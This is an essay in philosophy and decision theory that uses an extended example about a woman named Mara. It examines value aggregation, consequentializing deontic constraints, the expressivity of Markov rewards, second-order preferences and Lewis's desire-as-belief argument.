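We can see why by rating the carols, which score 3 for music and 2 for family. Let the wasted evening have an overall utility of 0, the violin 4 and the visit 4.8. Now take a ticket with a 30% chance of the violin, a 25% chance of the visit and a 45% chance of a wasted evening. Its expected score for music is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and for family it is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The ticket is level with the carols on both values, so by the last premise it is level with them overall. Its overall utility is 0.3 × 4 + 0.25 × 4.8 = 2.4, so that must be the utility of the carols. This is just what we get by weighting their scores at 0.4 and 0.6. The same method works for other evenings, though high scores on both values need a slightly different comparison. (According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's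 own proof contained a mistake, and later authors supplied several new ones.)

*Measure of Morality* (2025) also assumes that there is an option for every combination of scores, which ensures that only one set of weights fits the overall utilities. Without this assumption, several sets may fit, as happened with time and fuel in Shanghai.

In one respect the theorem suits a single person better than a society. People disagree about how likely things are, and *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that an agent acting for two people with different beliefs may have to change the weight it gives each of them as it learns more. Mara uses the same credences whether she is thinking about music or family, so her weights can stay fixed.

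The theorem doesn't specify what her weights should be. We got 0.4 and 0.6 from the overall utilities of the violin and the visit, so she must already have ranked gambles between them.

*A fungibility theorem* offers an argument for people who have no such overall ranking yet. Each policy, meaning a plan for the rest of one's life, has an expected score on every value, and one can also choose between policies at random. If no alternative to a policy would do better on one value without doing worse on another, that policy maximises some weighted sum of the scores. So if Mara's policy maximises no such sum, she could choose another that does better on at least one of her values and no worse on the rest.

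Commenters on the essay object that a sensible way of choosing may need different weights for different sets of options. Suppose Mara always divides her evenings equally between the violin and her brother, and averages 5 for music and 4 for family. In months when she has a good teacher, practice counts double, so she averages 10 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, equal division maximises the weighted sum in ordinary months only if the weight on music is 4/9, and in months with a good teacher only if it is 2/7.

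One reply is that she should plan for both kinds of month together. If they are equally common, she averages 7.5 for music and 4 for family. She could instead visit her brother every evening in ordinary months and practise every evening in teaching months, which is the plan that scores highest with fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6. She would average 10 for music and still 4 for family. This is a strong argument if the averages are all she cares about. But she may want both music and family in every month, in which case the new plan may not be better, despite its higher average for music.

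### Which premise should a critic reject?

A critic who thinks that values interact should reject the premise that gambles are level overall whenever they are level on every value. The first ticket gives Mara either both goods or neither, and the second gives her exactly one of them. The tickets are level on music and on family, but she may reasonably care whether she gets both goods together. The critic can still accept that two *certain* evenings are level overall if they are level on every value. He can also accept the expected-utility conditions, because Mara can meet all of them even if she rates playing for her brother at 12.

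A defender of the theorem could answer that Mara has a third value, sharing music with her brother. The tickets differ on that value, so the example doesn't refute the premise. But if we may add a new value to the list whenever two old ones interact, any overall ranking that meets the expected-utility conditions will count as a weighted sum. The theorem is a substantial claim about Mara's values only if she settles the list beforehand.

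Some critics of the original theorem have rejected a different premise, that a society's preferences meet the expected-utility conditions. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a society may prefer tossing a coin between two people to giving one of them the benefit outright, which conflicts with those conditions. His reason was fairness, which hardly applies here because Mara doesn't treat music unfairly if she never plays. Someone who thinks music and family cannot always be ranked against each other would instead deny that her overall ranking is complete.

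How badly the premise fails also matters. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of agreement conditions like this one still leave the overall utility close to a weighted sum. If Mara rated playing for her brother at 9, the sum of her scores, 8.8, would be a good approximation, but if she rates it at 12, the sum leaves out more than a quarter of its worth.

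## Can ratings of outcomes do the work of ratings of actions in situations?

Mara scores outcomes, and an outcome keeps its score in every situation where she could bring it about. In her table, the visit scores 7 whatever else she could have done that evening. We could instead score actions in situations, so that the same action can score high in one situation and low in another. If u(o) is the score of outcome o, and v(s, a) is the score of action a in situation s, then an agent who goes by outcomes picks the action whose outcome has the highest u, while an agent who goes by actions in situations picks the action with the highest v.

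We can always turn outcome scores into action scores by giving each action the score of the outcome it leads to. It is less clear whether we can always do the reverse.

### The last apple

Suppose a dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket. She takes nothing because she thinks it would be rude to take the last one. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices like these are consistent without considering something besides the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

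No scores for "apple" and "nothing" produce both choices. She takes nothing when one apple is left, which requires u(nothing) to be greater than u(apple), but she takes an apple when two are left, which requires the reverse. Equal scores would make taking the last apple as good as leaving it, and she thinks taking it is worse. Scores for actions in situations can represent both choices. With one apple in the basket, taking it scores 0 and declining scores 1, while with two apples, taking one scores 1 and declining scores 0.

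Outcome scores can handle another of Sen's examples, which looks similar. A man would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, he stays at home. Suppose he scores tea in a house without drugs at 3, staying at home at 2, tea in a house where people take cocaine at 1, and taking cocaine himself at 0. If he at first thinks there is a 10% chance that people take cocaine in the acquaintance's house, tea is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so he goes. The offer makes him sure that they do, so tea is then worth only 1 and he stays at home. The longer menu changes his beliefs about the tea, whereas the guest in the apple example learns nothing about the first apple from seeing a second one.

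*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura 2008) keeps a single ranking for the guest and adds a list of the choices that her norms forbid. She ranks an apple above nothing, but the list rules out taking an apple when it is the only one. She then picks the highest-ranked option that the list allows. An advantage of this approach is that it records that she would have liked the apple. But the items on the list are actions in situations, so the ranking of outcomes no longer determines her choices by itself. The list can also contain almost anything. If it forbids everything a person doesn't choose, then a ranking that ties all outcomes will fit whatever she does.

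### Describing the outcome more fully

A more common repair is to say we described the guest's outcomes badly. She cares about more than whether she eats an apple, so "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different outcomes for her. Both of her choices follow if she rates taking an apple and leaving one at 2, taking nothing at 1, and taking the last apple at 0. This repair is legitimate because an outcome was supposed to include everything the agent cares about.

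It is hard to know how much of the choice situation to include in each option. Dietrich and List (2017) point out in *What Matters and How it Matters* that if we include all of it, every pattern of choices fits some ranking, because no option occurs in two situations and so no choice can conflict with another. Suppose a guest takes an apple whenever the number in the basket is prime, and can give no reason for it. We can score "taking an apple from a basket of seven" at 1, "taking an apple from a basket of eight" at 0, and so on. These scores only restate her choices, so we couldn't use them to predict what she would do with a basket of a size we hadn't seen.

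John Broome worried that this would make even transitivity an empty requirement. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Sightseeing bores him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. The circle disappears if we split "home" in two. From best to worst, he then ranks staying at home instead of going to Rome, going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering. But in discussing Broome's worry, Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* explains that transitivity may not require anything if we can always remove circles this way.

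Broome answered that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice could be such a difference, but the difference between seven apples and eight could not. Gustafsson applied a similar test to the money pump when he treated a visit Mara has paid for needlessly as the same outcome as a visit that costs a pound.

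The restriction is a problem for followers of Hume who think that reason requires only that a person's preferences fit together, because applying it requires knowing which individual preferences are irrational. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends a moderate version of the Humean view against this argument. It replies that standard decision theory assumes the description of a decision captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not address whether that description is legitimate.

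Broome's test also seems too strict if we only want to record what a person values. A superstitious guest may think it worse to take an apple from a basket of thirteen. An accurate record of her values has to include this, even if no rational person would care about the number. We need evidence that she cares about it, apart from the choice we are trying to explain. For instance, she might avoid sitting at a table of thirteen people.

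It is harder to get such evidence from Maurice's choices. He can't choose directly between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering, because these belong to different situations. We would have to ask him which he thinks is worse. So the fuller ranking contains comparisons that he can judge but can't act on.

### Killing one person to prevent five killings

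Suppose Mara can prevent a stranger from killing five people only by killing one innocent person herself, and she refuses. If we score outcomes by the number of killings, she ought to kill, because five killings are worse than one. Robert Nozick distinguished the aim of minimising violations of rights from a side constraint, which forbids a person to violate a right even to prevent more violations. We can easily represent a side constraint with action scores by scoring killing lower than refusing in every situation.

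Some philosophers try to represent duties as ratings of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this project, called consequentializing, as constructing a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts as a theory about duties. A person who does her duty under that theory can then say that she is bringing about the best available outcome. In 1993, James Dreier proposed counting the features of an action that the theory treats as relevant among the action's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, one bad consequence of breaking a promise is that someone has broken a promise. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, also defended the idea that a theory of duties can take the form of a theory of value. Douglas Portmore later argued that every remotely plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that yields the same verdicts.

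To represent Mara's refusal, the ranking of outcomes has to count "someone has killed" as a bad consequence and also be relative to the agent, since the stranger's five killings would otherwise count against her one. One killing by Mara is then worse relative to her than five by the stranger, although his own killings are the worse ones relative to him. This need not be a problem for anyone who wants to represent only Mara's values, because her utility function is meant to rank outcomes only for her.

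Time causes a further difficulty. Suppose Mara knows that unless she kills one person today, she herself will kill five next week. A ranking of outcomes that counts only her own killings puts killing today above refusing. If she would still refuse, the ranking must also depend on the time, and count a killing today as worse than her killings later. Next week, it must count that week's killings as the worst. Her outcome scores therefore change from week to week, although she has not changed her mind about anything. If she rates actions in situations instead, she can give killing the same low score throughout.

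According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, when outcomes are rated, an absolute constraint against lying becomes roughly an infinite disvalue that each agent assigns to her own lies. But a 1% chance of an infinite loss is also an infinite expected loss, so an agent guided by expected utility would have to treat a slight risk of lying as no better than a certain lie. Dreier's version instead gives avoiding the forbidden act strict priority over everything else, which creates a lexicographic ranking of a kind that a single scale of real numbers often can't represent.

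### Theories that no ranking of outcomes can match

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that there are limits to consequentializing. He takes the outcome of an action to be an entire possible world, meaning a complete way things might be. A choice situation consists of an agent and a finite set of worlds that she can choose from. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every situation, the permissible options are the ones ranked highest. A theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

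- **Agent neutrality:** what is permissible depends on the available worlds and not on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** at least one option is always permissible.
- **Dominance:** if x is permissible and y is wrong in some situation, then y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

Any theory with such a ranking satisfies the conditions. To prove the converse, Brown ranks world y at least as high as world x if y is permissible when x and y are the only options. Since at least one of them is always permissible, the ranking is complete.

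The ranking is also transitive. Suppose it were not, so that y ranks at least as high as x, and z at least as high as y, but z does not rank at least as high as x. Then z is wrong when the only alternative is x, so by dominance z is wrong when all three are available. If y were permissible among the three, dominance would make z wrong in a choice between y and z, but z is permissible there. So y is wrong among the three. Likewise, if x were permissible among the three, dominance would make y wrong in a choice between x and y, but y is permissible there. So x is wrong as well, and none of the three is permissible. That would be a dilemma, which the theory rules out. A similar argument shows that the permissible options in a larger set are the ones at the top of the ranking.

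Side constraints violate agent neutrality. Suppose that in one world Mara kills someone and the stranger kills nobody, and in another the stranger kills someone and Mara kills nobody. If Mara has to choose between these worlds, she ought to choose the second, and if the stranger has to choose, he ought to choose the first. One might reply that they are both trying to maximise the same thing, respect for rights relative to the agent, much as two runners both have the goal of winning. We could then rank pairs of a world and a person. But how a pair containing Mara compares with one containing the stranger makes no difference to what either of them ought to do, so many rankings fit equally well. Brown concludes that theories which give different people different aims are incompatible with the view that everyone ought to maximise a single thing, the good. That matters for the defence of consequentialism,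 but we can still use Mara's part of the ranking alone to represent Mara.

Dilemmas are a problem for action scores as well as outcome scores. Suppose Mara has promised the same evening to her brother and to a friend, and she believes that breaking a promise is always wrong. If "permissible" means having the highest score, at least one of her options will count as permissible, because there is always a highest score among finitely many options. To represent her belief that both options are wrong, we would need something like a minimum score for permissibility that neither reaches.

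The polite guest violates dominance, because taking an apple is wrong when there is one apple but permissible when there are two, though she could decline in both cases. Brown also considers a theory on which an option is permissible if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 100, 80 and 120, the 80 is wrong, since 80% of 120 is 96. If we replace the 120 with 60, the 80 becomes permissible, although the 100 is still available.

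Theodore Sider's theory of self-sacrifice also violates dominance. On this theory, an action is permissible if it produces the most well-being either for everyone or for everyone except the agent. Suppose Mara can benefit both herself and her brother, only her brother, or only herself, and each benefit is the same size. She may benefit both of them or only her brother, but not only herself. If she can no longer benefit both, she may benefit either one.

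These results assume that any agent could face any set of worlds, which Brown admits is unrealistic. A complete world includes how many apples were in the basket, so the two worlds in which the guest takes an apple are already different. Brown concedes that if we considered only situations that could really arise, no two agents might ever be able to choose between the same worlds, and agent neutrality would then rule nothing out. Dominance also seems to rule nothing out if no world can appear on two menus. So the proof shows a limit on outcome scores only if the same outcome can occur in different situations, which depends on how finely we describe outcomes.

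### Recording what matters in each context

Dietrich and List propose a format that represents the situation separately instead of including it in the outcome. Their "reasons structure" specifies which properties matter in each situation and how sets of these properties weigh against one another. For each available option, we list the relevant properties it has in that situation. An option is permissible if its set of properties weighs at least as much as that of every other available option.

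Two properties matter to the guest: whether she gets an apple, which depends only on the option, and whether she takes the last one, which depends on both the option and the context. Getting an apple without taking the last one ranks above having neither property, which ranks above having both. So she declines when there is one apple and takes one when there are two.

This is the same ranking as the one we got by redescribing the outcomes. Wolfgang Schwarz explains the connection by noting that Dietrich and List split finely described alternatives into coarser options and a context. The split lets us ask whether an option that is right in one context would still be right in another, and it allows different properties to matter in different contexts. At her brother's flat, for example, Mara may think it absurd to worry about taking the last apple, so all that matters there is getting an apple,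 and she takes it.

Two theories can permit exactly the same actions for different reasons, and Dietrich and List want to record those reasons too. A reasons structure can therefore distinguish Watson's two abstinent men. The celibate treats the pleasure of sex as a relevant property that other considerations outweigh, while the man who blames the devil doesn't treat it as relevant.

If there are finitely many sets of properties and the weighing of them is complete and transitive, we can still number the sets by rank and give each action in each situation the number of its set. But Dietrich and List don't require transitivity, and they can represent dilemmas by allowing the weighing to leave every available option unacceptable.

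Dietrich and List's format also needs a restriction. If "being this option in this context" counts as a relevant property, then every pattern of permissions fits some reasons structure. They suggest excluding such properties. That leaves a question like Broome's, but about which properties could matter to someone, and we can often answer it by asking her.

### Adding up scores over time

Action scores have a further limit when we add them up over many situations. In reinforcement learning, a method of training computer agents, a designer assigns a number, called a reward, to each action in each state the agent can be in. The agent tries to learn a policy, a rule that selects an action in every state, with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for less. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and what happens there, not on the earlier history.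 *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain preferences over policies.

Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions. Suppose Mara follows one rule for weekday evenings and another for weekend evenings. She wants to spend one part of the week with her brother and the other on the violin, and doesn't mind which part goes to which. Let a and b be the weekday totals for her brother and the violin, and let c and d be the corresponding weekend totals.

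| Weekdays | Weekend | Total score | Acceptable to Mara? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | Violin | a + d | Yes |
| Violin | Brother | b + c | Yes |
| Brother | Brother | a + c | No |
| Violin | Violin | b + d | No |

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would have to be larger than the second, so no choice of a, b, c and d can represent Mara's preference. If we give both acceptable policies the highest score, the other two get that score as well. The sums are equal because weekdays and weekends occur equally often whatever Mara does. If her actions affected how often she was in each state, the sums might not be equal.

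Mara can still represent her preference by numbers if she scores whole policies, giving 1 to the acceptable ones and 0 to the others. But she can't get those numbers by adding a score for weekdays to a score for the weekend, because what she wants at the weekend depends on what she does during the week. Separate scores for music and family failed in the same way when she cared about having both together.

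Abel and colleagues generated small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share that could fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient method for finding a suitable reward whenever one exists. But they proved that a preference can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

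Rewards can't represent another kind of preference, for a different reason. Mara might value being someone who would stand by her brother in a disaster, even if no disaster ever happens. Two policies that differ only in a state she never reaches earn the same rewards, so the total can't be higher for the policy on which she would stand by him.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits found by Abel and colleagues apply to rewards defined on the environment's own states. If we include some history in the states, Mara's two-part week is no longer a problem. A weekend after weekdays with her brother becomes a different state from a weekend after weekdays with the violin, so she can get 1 for switching activities and 0 for carrying on. This is the same fix as describing the apple as the last one, but the number of states can grow very large. If her last thirty evenings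 all matter and each could have gone in three ways, there are about 206 trillion histories to score. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could reasonably learn from rewards based on the whole history.

Another option is to keep several separate scores. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) gives exact conditions under which a single reward can pick out a set of acceptable policies, and shows that rewards with several dimensions can pick out any set of policies that involve no randomness. (This sets aside policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches, since no running total can tell them apart.) Two scores are enough for Mara, one counting evenings with her brother and the other counting evenings with the violin. Her acceptable weeks have five of one and two of the other, while her unacceptable weeks have seven of one and none of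 the other. Requiring at least two of each picks out the weeks she wants, though she is then no longer maximising a single total.

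## Can one numerical theory hold both desires and values?

Mara's desires and her judgements of worth have so far been in separate columns. A single theory might connect them by treating her values as preferences about her own preferences. Or it might say that a rational person desires things exactly as much as she believes they are good, so a rational person's two columns would match.

### Preferring to prefer

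Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974) discusses a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. In Jeffrey's decision theory, people rank propositions, such as "I smoke tonight". "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is also a proposition, so it has a place in the same ranking, and one set of numbers can represent both what a person prefers and what she would like to prefer.

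The number for a proposition, its desirability, is an average over the different ways in which it could be true. If S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one is true, then

V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × V(A and S₂) + …

Here V stands for desirability, and P(S₁ | A) is the person's credence in S₁ given A. Suppose Mara assigns an evening with her brother a desirability of 7 if she goes because she prefers to, but 2 if she spends it wishing she were smoking. She assigns 6 to an evening of smoking if she prefers it. If she thinks she is as likely to visit grudgingly as gladly, the visit has a desirability of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5, so she prefers smoking. But she would prefer to prefer the visit, because then she would go gladly and get 7, whereas preferring to smoke can give her at most 6.

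This conflict disappears if Mara is sure that she will do whatever she prefers. The news that she visits would then imply that she prefers to visit, so the visit would get 7 and rank above smoking. Jeffrey's formula can therefore represent his smoker only if the smoker thinks he may act against his preference. This restriction is mild, because most people who have tried to stop smoking know that they can act against their preferences.

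Preferring to prefer the visit gives Mara a reason to change her preferences, perhaps by taking a pill, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to visit tonight. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) argues that second-order preferences don't override first-order ones and matter only for actions that change or maintain a person's preferences. The numbers above support this. If Mara will go on wanting to smoke whatever she does tonight, she is choosing between smoking, valued at 6, and a grudging visit, valued at 2. The economic model in *Preference over preferences* instead defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it. On that definition, even a grudging visit could satisfy her second-order preference, because she would be behaving like someone who prefers her brother's company.

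Her brother is lonely, and Mara considers it worthwhile to keep him company even if she wants a cigarette all evening. Neither definition captures this judgement, because it is about the visit rather than her preferences.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argued that two levels of preference between single options are not enough. In the essay's best-known passage, reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what he should do and describe what he does. Sen says a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed that people can also rank whole preference orderings.

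There are six ways to rank Mara's three evenings without ties. She would put "brother, violin, smoking" at the top and perhaps her actual order of desire at the bottom, but she may also have views about the rankings in between. Suppose hypnosis would leave her with "violin, brother, smoking", while a month with her family would leave her with "brother, smoking, violin". If losing her taste for cigarettes matters more to her than putting her brother first, she ranks the result of the hypnosis higher. Another woman with the same desires and the same ideal might prefer the result of the month with her family. A ranking of rankings records this difference, which is missing from Mara's two columns.

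If her ranking of the six orders is complete and transitive, we can number them by counting, as we did with the evenings. But these numbers apply to ways of ranking evenings, and we can't tell from them why she puts an order where she does. Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to crave a drug to understand his patients, would rank highly an order that puts the drug first, though he doesn't value taking it.

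### Desiring things as much as one believes them good

David Lewis examined a more direct connection in "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996). According to what he called the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person desires a thing exactly to the extent that she believes it is good. If so, a rational person who becomes convinced that something is good must come to want it. Lewis sided with Hume, who held that no belief rationally requires a desire, and set out to refute the thesis as one attractive version of the anti-Humean view.

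Let A be any proposition and let A° (Lewis said "A halo") be the proposition that A is good. The thesis is that V(A) = P(A°), so the desirability of A equals the person's credence that A is good. Since credences run from 0 to 1, desirabilities must too. In this simple version, a thing is either good or not, and only the person's confidence varies. Suppose Mara is 50% confident that it would be good if her brother moved to her town. Then, if she is rational, her desire for him to move has a strength of 0.5.

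Mara's craving is not a counterexample, because the thesis concerns only rational people. She wants to smoke without believing that it would be good, and a defender can say that this mismatch is what is irrational about her. The thesis also doesn't presuppose objective values. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) point out in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* that "A is good" could mean that A would satisfy the person's own considered desires, and that many people who reject objective values would want a rational person's desires to match her beliefs about what would satisfy those considered desires.

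### Lewis's refutation

The short form of Lewis's argument, from 1996, needs four assumptions:

1. The thesis holds in every rational state of mind, and A° is the same proposition in all of them.
2. When a rational person learns something, her new credence in any proposition is her old credence in it given what she has learned. This is Bayesian updating.
3. She could learn any proposition that she doesn't already rule out.
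4. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. Bradley and Stefánsson call this Invariance.

By the thesis, V(A) equals P(A°). By Invariance, V(A) stays the same when Mara learns A. The thesis still holds after she learns A, so V(A) must also equal her new credence in A°, which is P(A° | A). Therefore P(A°) = P(A° | A), which means that A and A° must be independent. Mara's credence that the move would be good must be the same as her credence that it would be good given that it happens.

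Suppose she starts out with a credence of 1/2 that her brother will move and 1/2 that it would be good if he did, and she treats the two propositions as independent. A trustworthy friend who knows whether each is true then tells her only that at least one of them is.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| He moves, and it is good that he does | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He moves, and it is not good that he does | 1/4 | 1/3 |
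| He stays, but it would be good if he moved | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He stays, and it would not be good if he moved | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence that the move would be good is now 2/3, since it would be good in two of the three remaining cases. But it is good in only one of the two cases in which he moves, so her credence that it would be good *given that he moves* is still 1/2. Because these credences differ, she no longer treats the move's goodness as independent of whether he moves. The four assumptions imply that this independence holds in every rational state of mind, yet she lost it just by updating correctly.

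The particular numbers don't matter, because whenever all four possibilities have some initial credence, the friend's message raises P(A°) and leaves P(A° | A) unchanged. It doesn't help to say that desires match beliefs only approximately, or only in proportion. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the gap can be very large. If Mara's two initial credences were 1/10, the message would raise her credence that the move would be good to 10/19, or about 0.53, while her credence that it would be good given that he moves would stay at 0.1. Horacio Arló Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi added another negative result, stated in their title, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

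### What she could learn, and what she could cause

One can agree that people should update in the Bayesian way and still hold that some propositions couldn't be all that a person learns. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks this is the natural place to resist Lewis. It isn't obvious to him that Mara could receive purely factual information without changing any of her views about what is good. The friend's message is contrived, but it seems possible to send it, so a defender of the thesis would have to explain why a rational person couldn't take it at face value.

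Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek suggested in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that Lewis used the wrong decision theory. Jeffrey's formula weights each possibility by its probability given that A is true. Causal decision theory weights it by how probable it would be if A were brought about. Suppose that people who carry lighters get lung disease more often, but only because most of them smoke. Learning that you are carrying a lighter is then bad news, but throwing it away would not help your lungs. On the causal theory, learning that A is true can change A's value, so Lewis's argument does not work as he wrote it.

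Williams replies that the argument can be remade against several common versions of causal decision theory. If a person knows the objective chances, for example, a similar argument applies to the chances in place of her credences. He finds one version to which the argument doesn't apply, but he has other objections to that version. Byrne and Hájek also suggested that the refutation might apply only to hyper-idealised rational agents, but the thesis was meant to describe an ideal.

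### What "good" means after the news

Lewis assumes that "it would be good if he moved" expresses the same proposition before and after the friend's message. Hájek and Pettit drop this assumption. They require only that for each state of mind there is some proposition that A is good, and it may be a different one after the news. Mara's credence in the old proposition is now 2/3, while the desirability of the move is still 1/2. Her desire and belief match again if the sentence now expresses a proposition that is true in fewer possibilities and has a credence of 1/2.

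Lewis anticipated this reply and called it "too easy". We can nearly always find some proposition with the right credence, but that doesn't make it a claim about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of value give a reason for the shift. On the view that G. E. Moore called subjectivism, Mara's statement that the move would be good means that she approves of it, so the statement's content depends on her attitudes. On another theory, the right action is the one with the greatest expected goodness according to the agent's own credences, so what it means for an action to be right for Mara depends on her credences and can shift when she learns something.

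A familiar objection is that on such a view people no longer disagree. If Mara says that the move would be good and her brother says it wouldn't, she is reporting her approval and he is reporting his disapproval, and both may be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume they have similar minds will take a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, perhaps by missing some information. This explains why the two would keep talking, but it doesn't explain very well what they would be disagreeing about. Hájek and Pettit also acknowledge that Hume probably had in mind beliefs about a world independent of our desires, and their version of the thesis does not challenge his claim about those beliefs.

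Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also thinks that Lewis misunderstood "A is good". Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. Campbell argues that if the thesis is true, a person's credence that A is good is her credence in H given A. Because that credence is already conditional on A, learning A can't change it, so the independence that Lewis called unstable holds automatically.

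Lewis had argued against this sort of move in 1976, when he tried to prove that no proposition has a credence that always equals a given conditional credence, however a person's beliefs change. Campbell replies that this proof is controversial and would in any case be a new argument against the desire-as-belief thesis. A weaker point in Campbell's own proof is the premise that it would be good if something good happened. The proof requires that one can ask whether goodness is itself good, and the thesis can be stated without allowing that question.

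### Two friends overboard

All these replies keep the idea that a thing is either good or not good. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this idea makes the simple thesis false even without Invariance. They imagine sailing with two good friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard and will drown without help. We are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about saving Bob. But saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one.

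On the thesis's scale, "twice as desirable" means that saving Ann for certain is as desirable as an even chance of saving both friends or neither. The desirability of saving both can't be more than 1, so the desirability of saving Ann can't be more than 1/2. If the thesis is true, we can then be no more confident that saving Ann would be good than that a fair coin will land heads. If six friends had fallen in, we could be no more confident that saving any one of them would be good than that a fair die will land on six.

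Suppose we are 90% confident that saving Ann would be good and 95% confident that saving both her and Bob would be. The thesis then implies that the second rescue adds only about 5% to the desirability. Yet anyone who had pulled Ann out of the water would still take considerable risks for Bob, and would not be irrational to do so. This counts against a defender who denies that saving both is so much better. The example counts equally against the causal version of the thesis and Hájek and Pettit's version, because they too allow only two levels of goodness.

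### Expected goodness

In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) had already proposed a thesis that allows for degrees of goodness, under which a rational person desires a thing to an extent equal to its expected goodness. For each degree i, let Gᵢ be the proposition that the world is good to degree i. Then V(A) is the sum, over all degrees, of i × P(Gᵢ | A).

Suppose Mara's brother has an even chance of finding steady work if he moves. She thinks things would be good to degree 10 if he moves and finds work, 2 if he moves and doesn't, and 0 if he stays. The expected goodness of the move is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so on Broome's thesis she should want it to degree 6. The thesis can also handle the case of the friends in the water, since we can be nearly certain that saving Ann would be good to degree 50 and that saving both would be good to degree 100.

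Broome thinks that Hume's followers and their opponents should both accept this. They will still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. Daskal (2010), in *Absolute value as belief*, also blames Lewis's formulation, which he says no sensible anti-Humean would endorse. He develops another that escapes arguments of this kind.

If there are only two degrees of goodness, 1 and 0, Broome's formula reduces to the credence that things are good given A. Lewis also considered this version, which he called "desire by necessity", but he did not try to refute it. He described it as "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". On Campbell's reconstruction, Lewis thought this because the version implies that all rational people desire the same objective good, while he was targeting a more modest view that allows them to value different things.

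Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula once we divide the possible worlds into levels of goodness. If every world in level i has a desirability of i, their average desirability is also i, and Jeffrey's formula for V(A) becomes Broome's. This makes the thesis very secure, but its content depends on what the levels record. Someone could believe that an evening without cigarettes was better in every way, still desire the evening with them more, and satisfy Jeffrey's formula. She would violate Broome's thesis only if the levels recorded her beliefs about goodness and not her desires. Williams adds that an anti-Humean may want more than this, such as an account of how the belief that it would be good to give *this* money to charity moves a person to give it.

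### Do we still desire what we already have?

Bradley and Stefánsson's main objection to Lewis concerns Invariance. On the usual interpretation of Jeffrey's theory, which Leonard Savage suggested to him, desirability measures how much a person would welcome the news that a proposition is true. A tautology such as "either he moves or he doesn't" is no news at all, so Jeffrey set its desirability at zero. But his formula also makes it an average:

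V(tautology) = P(he moves) × V(he moves) + P(he stays) × V(he stays)

As Mara becomes more confident that her brother will move, the first term gets more weight in the average. When she is certain, V(he moves) must equal V(tautology), which is zero. So unless the move was neutral from the start, learning that it has happened changes its desirability, and Invariance is false.

This fits how people treat good news. Mara might offer to pay for the van if that would persuade her brother to move nearby, but once he has moved, she wouldn't pay anything to make it true that he has. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates says that people desire only what they lack.

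With the figures above and a credence of 1/2 that he moves, the expected goodness of Mara's situation before she hears anything is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. We can measure each possibility relative to this 3, or relative to the 6 she expects once she knows he has moved.

| What happens | Goodness on a fixed scale | Measured from what she expects before the news | Measured from what she expects after it |
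|---|---|---|---|
| He moves and finds work | 10 | +7 | +4 |
| He moves and finds no work | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| He stays | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| The move, on average | 6 | +3 | 0 |

Before Mara learns that he is moving, the move is 3 better than what she expects, and afterwards it is neutral. On the fixed scale it is 6 both before and after. Williams sets out Lewis's argument with the values of complete possibilities held constant. Invariance then follows from Jeffrey's averaging, because learning that he moves doesn't change how likely he is to find work *if* he moves. On this assumption, the neutral point has to shift as Mara learns things. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this option but regard it as a non-standard reading of Jeffrey.

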